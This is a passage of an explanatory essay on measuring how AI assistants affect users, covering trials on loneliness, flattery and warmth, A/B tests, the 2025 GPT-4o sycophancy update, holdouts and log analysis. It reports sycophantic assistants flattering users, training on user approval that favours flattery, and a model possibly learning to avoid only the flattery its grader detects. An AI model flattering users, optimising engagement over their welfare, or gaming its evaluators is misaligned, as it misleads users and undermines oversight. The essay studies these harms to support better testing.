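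The calculation also assumes that the instruction affects people only through the conversations, but a daily task about their feelings might itself make people more aware of being lonely. Researchers could measure how much of the harm came from the chatbot by adding a third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary. People who talk to a chatbot because a survey company asked them to may also get less out of it than people who choose to.

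In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants were not looking for company from ChatGPT. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

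Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, with a margin of error of about 0.09. The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). The two groups did not differ significantly in mood, general well-being or time spent working.

Some participants described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from an assistant, such as getting a recipe from a relative or brainstorming with a colleague. Losing these exchanges could be a small, diffuse harm that no reviewer would find in a transcript. An assistant may supply a good recipe, but the user has missed a short conversation with her mother, and she may miss hundreds of these in a year. However, only 7.7% of answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% reported little or no change in the person's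 social life.

Other explanations are possible. About 9% of the answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on a device, and giving up another absorbing website might have had the same effect. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who stayed off AI for 14 days earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day. The results may not apply to people who would refuse to give up their assistant for $40 a week, who may be the most dependent.

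Together, the French and American trials are fairly good evidence that using assistants can make people slightly lonelier. But they tested different things, since the French participants added personal conversations to their lives while the Americans gave up a tool they used mostly for work and information.

### Flattery and warmth over several weeks

Trials in which people start or stop using an assistant can't show which of its features causes harm. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated flattery. They included a neutral assistant, whereas the earlier experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with disapproval. GPT-4o wrote the neutral assistant's replies, and a second step removed any language that validated or affirmed the user.

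They began by asking 228 people what they wanted when they needed advice about a personal situation. People valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and praise and validation (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI, and they wanted practical information about equally from both. Yet when 391 other people discussed a real situation with an assistant, the flattering version got higher ratings than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), which the first group had valued more from someone close to them.

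In another experiment, 592 people talked to one of these assistants and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. Those whose assistant had flattered them expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

The main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Each participant either had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant or was in a control group that had none. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

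People were still more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from their assistant, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the flattering assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven, d = 0.20). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

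The study found no effect on the other three main outcomes, which were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above the average person. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, though the researchers had planned to look for it. They think satisfaction fell because the flattering assistant made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did. A statistical analysis supports this explanation, though the researchers didn't randomly assign how well understood people felt.

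The choice of topics probably made the effects larger than they would be in everyday use, where people also ask assistants about recipes and spreadsheets. But participants had only four conversations a week, and the assistant remembered nothing between them, which may have made the effects smaller. The effects were no larger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. That suggests a small loss spread over many users, although it doesn't rule out a badly affected minority with some unmeasured trait.

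Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether flattery turns people against the other person in a conflict. In their experiment, 1,099 participants each had a single conversation with an assistant. Those who talked to the flattering assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured a different outcome, willingness to make amends, but Ibrahim's result makes it more likely that criticism made some of Cheng's participants conciliatory and that flattery had less effect than Cheng's comparison implied.

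In a separate study, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, for three turns each. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Users' preferences after three turns may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people's reactions to a warm, relationship-seeking assistant change over a month. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the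 user.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the advantage was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Much training relies on ratings of first conversations, which here would have overstated the lasting advantage of the warm versions almost threefold.

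Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants with relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month even as people felt less and less understood by the assistant. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that also occurs in addiction. But sadness increased mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the increase may partly reflect how people feel about any goodbye. Attachment and appeal were both highest with moderately warm versions.

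Four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. The trial also tested the effect of memory by giving some assistants access to the user's earlier conversations. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them.

### Relief that doesn't last

Other studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested companion chatbots they had built. Talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. According to Moen, 922 people completed a week-long version of the experiment, and those who talked to the chatbot were less lonely afterwards than the control group on four of the seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's performance did.

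De Freitas and his colleagues measured loneliness right after sessions of about 15 minutes. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026) examined whether the relief from such sessions accumulates with repeated use. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted with a supportive chatbot, texted with a fellow student picked at random, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

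PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that texting with the chatbot improved students' mood immediately afterwards, but that after two weeks they were just as lonely as the students who kept a journal. Only those who texted another student had become less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. The researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it (UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026)). The trial had around 100 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit of the chatbot over the journal.

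The two findings are compatible. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is a week later, and a user who judges the chatbot by how she feels right after using it will notice only the relief.

Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The article describes no comparison group. People often join such programmes when they feel particularly lonely, and many would have felt better after a few months anyway.

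### Which effects grow over time?

| Study | What the researchers varied | People and duration | Main social result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text; type of conversation | 981, four weeks | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | A daily personal conversation, or usual behaviour | 12,365, 28 days | More loneliness and more dinners alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | Giving up AI for 14 days or one | 625, two weeks | Less loneliness, more contact in person |
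| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or none | 1,364, three weeks | With flattery, less social satisfaction but the same time with others |
| Kirk and colleagues | Degree of warmth | 2,028, four weeks | With warmth, more attachment as appeal faded |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | Chatbot, human partner or journal | 296, two weeks | Chatbot no better than a journal |
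| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot conversation or control | 922, one week | Less loneliness right after a conversation |

An effect found after several weeks may have developed sooner. In the flattery trial, the shift towards seeking advice from the assistant appeared early and stayed about the same size. But the difference in how well users felt the assistant understood them grew over time, even though the assistant had no memory.

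Kirk and colleagues found clearer growth when they compared people who discussed emotional subjects with people who discussed politics. On a 100-point scale, the emotional group's reliance on the assistant was 7 points higher in the first week and 10 points higher by the fourth. The difference in how comfortable the two groups felt sharing personal information grew from 4 points to 9.

In the deactivation trial, the gap between the two groups' daily numbers of social interactions grew over time. Two weeks after the trial ended, the 14-day group also felt more competent and more autonomous than the other group (by 0.18 standard deviations each), though neither difference had been significant at the end of the trial. A shorter study would have missed these results. However, the trial measured how competent people felt, and none of the trials in the table tested whether people had lost a skill.

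The French trial can't show when loneliness rose, because it measured people only at the start and the end. Participants may have become lonelier in the first few days and then stayed at that level, or they may have grown lonelier each week. The two patterns have very different implications for someone who uses an assistant for years.

The results are most consistent on loneliness. None of the trials that lasted two weeks or more found that talking to a chatbot made people less lonely by the end. The results differ on contact with other people, which fell in the French trial, rose when Americans gave up AI, and did not change with flattery. This is partly because the studies compared different things. In the flattery comparison, both groups used an assistant for the same number of sessions, so neither had more free time.

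Results for general well-being also conflict. The French participants became less satisfied with life and their mood became more depressed, while in the other two studies neither flattery nor two weeks without AI had a significant effect on mood. All three results could be correct, because the French trial was large enough to detect much smaller effects than the others. The daily task that the French researchers set could also explain the difference.

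### Who drops out, and what the rest report

People who leave a study early can distort its results, especially if more of them leave one group than another. In the deactivation trial, 85.9% of the 14-day group finished, compared with 74.3% of the one-day control group, probably because the 14-day group had more money to gain by staying. If the control group lost its least lonely members, perhaps because they were too busy for surveys, the trial would overstate the benefit of giving up AI. It would understate the benefit if the loneliest members left instead.

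The plan for the French trial includes Lee bounds, a check for this problem. The analyst removes people from the group with fewer drop-outs until the completion rates are equal. She does this once with the highest scorers and once with the lowest, and sees how far the result moves. In the deactivation trial, this would mean removing about 36 of the 263 people who finished in the 14-day group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that could move the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, far more than the effect of 0.10.

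Such extreme drop-out is unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left. But this weighting can correct only for the traits they had recorded. Drop-out is less of a concern in the flattery trial because the rates did not differ significantly between groups. About 16% of the people with an assistant left before completing all their sessions. In the trial of warm and cold assistants, 89% finished.

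Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, and people can be wrong even about simple facts. Two weeks after the deactivation trial, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the other group (by 0.43 standard deviations). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants may have misjudged their use or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Those who shared their records may also have differed from the other participants, and the records did not cover other assistants.

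Ratings of other people can also shift because the rater's standards change. After three weeks with a flattering assistant, a user may rate her friends lower as listeners even though they listen as well as before. In the flattery trial, that change may itself be the harm. In other studies it would be a measurement problem, which concrete questions help to avoid. "How many dinners did you eat alone last week?" is easier to answer consistently than "How lonely are you?"

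Mitchell and colleagues add that participants may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. Someone who would normally tell an assistant about her marriage may stick to less personal subjects. Trials also include only people willing to take part, and fixed schedules don't reproduce how people use assistants when they feel the need.

### Short trials and old models

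Four weeks is a short time for dependence to develop. In the deactivation trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, which hints at the effects of longer use. How many minutes a day they used it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. But people chose when to open their accounts, and those who did so early may differ in other ways, such as working alone at a computer.

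Trials that assign individuals also can't reproduce a world in which everyone uses assistants. The Americans who gave up AI could still ask friends and colleagues for help. If a user's friends are also used to consulting an assistant, they may be less inclined to talk a problem through with her. A trial that changes only her behaviour would miss this.

Models change so quickly that a developer would probably replace one before a year-long trial of it ended. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Kirk and colleagues used a model that Meta released in 2024. Deactivation trials avoid part of this problem because participants give up whatever assistant they currently use. These trials will also remain possible once almost everyone has used an assistant.

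Results stay useful for longer when researchers study a feature instead of a product. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking and found that scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28 on the scale used in their trial, where −1 is the coldest version and +1 the warmest. Anyone can score a new model the same way and look up how much attachment that degree of warmth produced in the trial. The forecast would fail if the new model affected people through something the trial didn't vary, such as a lifelike voice.

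## A/B tests and other product experiments

Most of those trials relied on paid volunteers, and several used models that were already out of date. A company can run experiments on its current assistant with millions of people who use it for their own purposes. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users a new version, leaves the rest on the existing one and compares the two groups.

Large groups let a company detect tiny changes. With 500,000 users in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.0056. For the hypothetical weekly chore, with its standard deviation of 100 minutes, that is 34 seconds a week. But the company could detect this difference only if it measured how long the chore takes. In its small A/B tests of ChatGPT, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side replies users prefer, and patterns of use.

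Usage metrics can improve when the assistant gets worse. Suppose a user asks how to descale her coffee machine. One version gives complete instructions, and she doesn't come back that day. Another leaves out the rinsing step, so she returns an hour later to ask why her coffee tastes of vinegar, which doubles the number of sessions.

### What a seven-day test counts

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe how a team at Meta tests versions of an assistant. Each A/B test takes seven days and measures engagement. The team has more candidate versions than it can test, so it built a tool to forecast the results before any user sees a new version.

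The tool starts with a classifier trained on logged conversations to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours. Each candidate version answers the same 4,832 prompts, and the classifier scores the answers. A formula then combines the difference in average scores with three other facts about the versions, such as whether one is a more capable model. Of 113 later comparisons, 68 showed a clear effect on engagement, and the tool correctly predicted the direction of 58. It never predicted the wrong direction, whereas the classifier alone did so 31 times.

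The researchers state that "the optimization target is not user welfare". They add that a six-hour return doesn't distinguish a user who found the assistant useful from one who didn't, and that teams should not use the forecast to decide what to launch. Still, a forecast that takes few resources lets a team choose from many more versions. If some versions bring people back by leaving answers incomplete, the team is more likely to find and pick one.

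A user can also keep coming back without being better off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold assistants, participants' attachment grew without any discernible gain in emotional health. A company that measured only return visits could mistake that attachment for satisfaction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of an A/B test involved a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each scoring replies for a quality such as correctness, helpfulness or safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

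For example, suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank reply. If user approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores 7.2 and the flattering one 7.4, so training favours the flattering reply.

The update also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions, which would show whether one change caused most of the sycophancy or whether the changes amplified one another's effects.

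The finished model did well in offline tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

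OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over its testers' impressions. It began the launch on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users preferred replies from the winning candidate version of ChatGPT, which staff called "HH", and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel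 to discuss the problem.

This differs from OpenAI's account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the sycophancy before launch, and better tests might not have changed the decision.

The version that OpenAI restored, called "GG", was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and GG was one of them. An A/B test against GG could show only how much more HH flattered people than GG did. To detect gradual drift, a company must also compare each candidate with a fixed older version.

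Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked them, so engineers kept using these signals despite warnings from some staff that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

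### What changed in release tests

After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

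By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of real replies and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

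Measuring sycophancy in A/B tests, as the GPT-5 system card does, is an improvement on asking only whether users liked the replies. But the card gives no absolute rate for these tests, so a fall of 69% could mean from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. A rate per reply also can't be used to tell whether a few users receive most of the flattery.

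Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it friendlier. Internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. In October 2025 the company updated the default model again to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65–80%. The company later retired GPT-4o, partly because it had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal story in To Vima. The new release tests did not prevent the teasers of March 2026.

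### Holdouts and effects that reverse

A company can measure the longer-term effects of a change by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities on how well short tests predict long-term results.

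The experts thought short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. At Netflix, for example, researchers found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the experts also described exceptions, many involving the quality of what users saw.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
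| Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and pages full of adverts | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

In these cases a two-week test would have favoured the worse product. These cases may be unusual. The experts thought reversals are overrepresented in published research because they make interesting papers. But companies seldom run long experiments, so there is little systematic evidence on how common reversals are.

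Every result in the table measures use. People eventually used Bing less when it gave them bad results, but someone who has come to depend on a flattering assistant may use it more every year. A company running a long holdout would count that increase as a success unless it also asked users about their lives outside the app.

A developer could run a holdout on an assistant by giving a random 0.1% of users a plainer style for a year and sending them and a matching group the same survey every three months. With ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025, the plainer-style group would have had 500,000 people, far more than the 39,200 per group needed to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The sample would still be large enough if only a tenth of them answered, although the people who answer may not be typical.

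Frequent model updates make long tests harder. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a year-long test of one version would have denied people several improvements. The developer could instead apply the plainer style to each new model, but the test would then measure the style's overall effect across several models, without showing how much each model contributed.

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o episode don't mention a long-term holdout, and Meta's paper covers tests of a week or less. Companies publish few of their experiments, so this is weak evidence about whether they run long-term ones.

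### How users learn to ignore adverts

A holdout shows the total effect of a change but not how much of it comes from users changing their habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, three Google researchers, separated out that part in *Focusing on the long-term* (2015), a study of "ads blindness", in which people who see too many poor adverts learn to ignore them.

In one design, Google shows one group more adverts than another for several weeks, then shows both groups the same pages. If the first group still clicks less, the difference must come from what people learned earlier. In another design, Google compares people who have seen the extra adverts for weeks with a fresh random group who see them for only a day. Both groups see the same pages that day, so any difference again reflects learning.

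Learning often follows a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

learned effect after t days = α × (1 − e^(−βt))

where α is the final effect and β is the speed of learning. Suppose users eventually click 10% less and reach half of that drop after 60 days. A two-week test would detect a drop of only 1.5%. Google used such estimates to halve the number of adverts on its mobile search pages, because showing more would have taught people to ignore them.

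The same method would work for flattery. Suppose that after eight weeks, users of a flattering assistant ask it for personal advice three times a week, and users of a neutral one ask twice. The company then gives everyone the neutral version. If the first group now asks 2.6 times a week and the second still asks twice, then 0.6 of the one extra weekly request came from a habit that outlasts the flattery, and the other 0.4 depended on the flattering replies. The company should measure this soon after the switch, before the habit fades.

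*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper by Microsoft researchers, notes that companies usually reserve Google's approach for a few experiments because it is complicated to set up. The paper proposes estimating learning from how an ordinary test's results change over time. This is easier, but seasonal changes can distort the estimate. For example, if students use a flattering assistant differently during exams, that difference could be mistaken for learning.

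### Guardrails and stand-ins

Another way to protect users is a guardrail metric, a measure that a new version must not worsen even if it does well on its main goal. Websites commonly use crashes or loading times. An assistant's guardrails could include the share of replies that flatter the user or the share of people who give up while cancelling a subscription. OpenAI's checks for sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5 could serve as a guardrail, though the system card doesn't give a level that would stop a launch.

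A guardrail needs a stricter test than "no significant rise". Suppose 4% of replies are sycophantic in both groups, and a company checks 5,000 replies from each, all from different users. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 percentage points, so the new version's true rate could be nearly a fifth higher than the old one's. To rule out a rise of more than 0.2 points, the company would need to check about 74,000 replies per group. OpenAI gave no margin of error in its notice about the friendlier GPT-5, so readers can't tell how large an increase its tests could have missed.

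A guardrail on flattery doesn't measure what happens to users. Li and colleagues, who proposed the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, distinguish an assistant's behaviour (such as repeated endorsement) from changes in use (such as seeking more advice) and from outcomes (such as being less satisfied with other people). A company that wants to claim its users are better off has to measure outcomes.

If the outcome takes a year to appear, a company can look for an early signal that predicts it. Researchers call a forecast from several such signals a surrogate index:

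predicted long-term effect = b₁ × (early effect on signal 1) + b₂ × (early effect on signal 2) + …

If a company estimates the weights, b, from ordinary usage data, it may mistake a correlation caused by users' traits for a causal effect. For example, people with plenty of free time use an app a lot both this week and next year, but a change that increases use this week may not have a lasting effect. When researchers compared such estimates with a 21-month experiment on Pandora, a music service, some estimates had the wrong sign.

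Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer weights based on past long-term experiments, but chance differences between groups can distort these weights. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will score higher both early and late, and the early signal will seem to predict the outcome. The solution is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The two halves don't share the same chance differences, so any remaining relationship is more likely to be real.

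To build an index for loneliness, a developer could run 20 six-month tests, survey people at the end and check which signals from the first week predicted the results. One candidate is a change in how readily people turn to the assistant for personal advice, because that change appeared early in the flattery trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Meta's forecasting tool predicts A/B results from early signals, but the results it predicts are about engagement. Meta could use the same methods to predict welfare only if it first measured welfare in enough experiments.

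Signals also lose their value once teams try to improve them. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that starts sending a notification every seven days after finding that people who are active after seven days tend to stay. More people are then active on day seven, but they may be no more likely to stay.

### Asking later and using less

A thumbs-up measures approval within seconds, and Anthropic's researchers found that users tend to give high ratings even to some conversations that could distort their judgement. A company could instead wait two weeks, remind a random sample of users in each test group about a conversation they had, and ask whether they acted on the advice and would do so again.

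Some people will regret good advice because they were unlucky, such as a user who negotiates sensibly for a higher salary and loses the offer. Bad luck should be equally common in both groups, though, so a difference in regret would still suggest that the assistant caused it. A harder problem is that people can't regret a loss they haven't noticed. Someone who never apologised to her sister because an assistant told her she was right may still believe she was right two weeks later.

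In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction or how long it would wait before measuring it.

Companies and outside researchers can also test what happens when people use a product less. The economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. Participants spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. Many still used Facebook less after the experiment ended, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit.

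A second experiment, run with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 election, had about 35,000 participants. Staying off Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram by about 0.04.

The American trial by Zhao and colleagues already applied this design to AI assistants, with outside researchers and 625 people. A company could run a gentler version on a much larger scale. ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions. If OpenAI showed these reminders to a random half of users, it could estimate the effect of using ChatGPT less:

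effect per minute = difference in the outcome / difference in minutes of use

If the reminders cut use by four minutes a day and people spent one more minute a day with friends, each minute away from ChatGPT would add 15 seconds with friends. As with the daily task in the French trial, this estimate is valid only if the reminders affect people solely by changing how much they use ChatGPT.

### Who chooses the metric?

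Companies have good reasons to rely on A/B tests. A test takes days and runs on the product people actually use, including its memory and hidden instructions. Its subjects include busy people who would never join a study, and it catches many faults before they reach all users.

They can also argue that adults are entitled to the assistant they prefer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Some users want what others call flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about it, while about 9% raised serious concerns. A company that removed all warmth from its assistant would impose its own taste on people who had found comfort in that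 warmth.

The argument from preference is strongest when people can see what they are getting. A user who picks a "friendly" personality from a menu has made a choice, but one who clicks thumbs-up on a reply that calls her plan brilliant may do so because she believes the praise. The April update also shows that preferences depend on how a company collects them. People in the A/B test liked HH, yet within two days of launch many users were publicly complaining about it. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority whose dislike was hidden in the test's average, or people may have noticed the flattery only after seeing it in dozens of replies.

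Critics worry most about incentives, because the company that profits from engagement also decides what to measure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" that December. Neither shows that OpenAI ignored its new sycophancy tests. But a team with a growth target has a reason to choose a lenient guardrail, or to explain away a bad result, as Amazon's managers could with their clearer sign-up pages. A company could reduce this risk by writing down its guardrails and their limits before each test.

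Outsiders can't check whether it kept to them, because they rarely see the results. Much of what the public knows about HH comes from employees who spoke to reporters. Regulators are now trying to get such records by legal means. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight states sued the company that October, mainly over its claims that its products are safe. They also cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it manipulates users to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If the cases go far enough, they could make internal test results public, as the Amazon case did.

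Consent is a further problem. Few users know which version of an assistant they have, and the people who received HH in the A/B test had no chance to refuse a more flattering version. In 2014 many people objected when Facebook revealed that it had altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' feeds to see how their own posts changed. Yet releasing an untested version to everyone exposes far more people to the same risk, also without asking them. For a test that lasts months or deliberately includes a suspected harm, a company could ask for volunteers and end the test early if they do badly, as medical researchers do. The test would lose some of the realism that makes A/B tests valuable, because volunteers may be less vulnerable than people who decline.

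## Reading usage logs at scale

A company can also study its users without running an experiment, because it already stores their conversations. There are far too many for staff to read, and most users would object if staff tried. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have models read the conversations and give researchers only counts and summaries.

### From conversations to counts

Anthropic studies usage logs with a tool called Anthropic Insights, originally named Clio. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how it works. Researchers write questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample. Software tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, the software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a name and a short description for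 each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, so that a description can't identify one person.

People check Claude's answers by labelling some conversations by hand, but only ones that users have agreed to share. In Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), three people labelled 100 such conversations, and Claude agreed with them on 84% to 94%, depending on the question. Users who share their conversations may be unusual, so Claude could be less accurate on conversations that aren't shared.

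The descriptions are less reliable than the tallies. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic warns that Claude also tends to interpret behaviour uncharitably. For example, it may describe a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". The company recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and descriptions only to learn what it looks like.

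### Anthropic's disempowerment study

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy before wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

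A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions, which they call "disempowerment potential". They compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor never misuses it.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The approximate rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

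| Distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude lets a wrong statistic pass (1 in 60) | Claude validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgement | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values (1 in 70) | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong (1 in 210) | The user trusts only its moral guidance (1 in 2,100) |
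| Action | The user asks about minor decisions, such as when to send a message (1 in 50) | The user regularly asks what to do (1 in 113) | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

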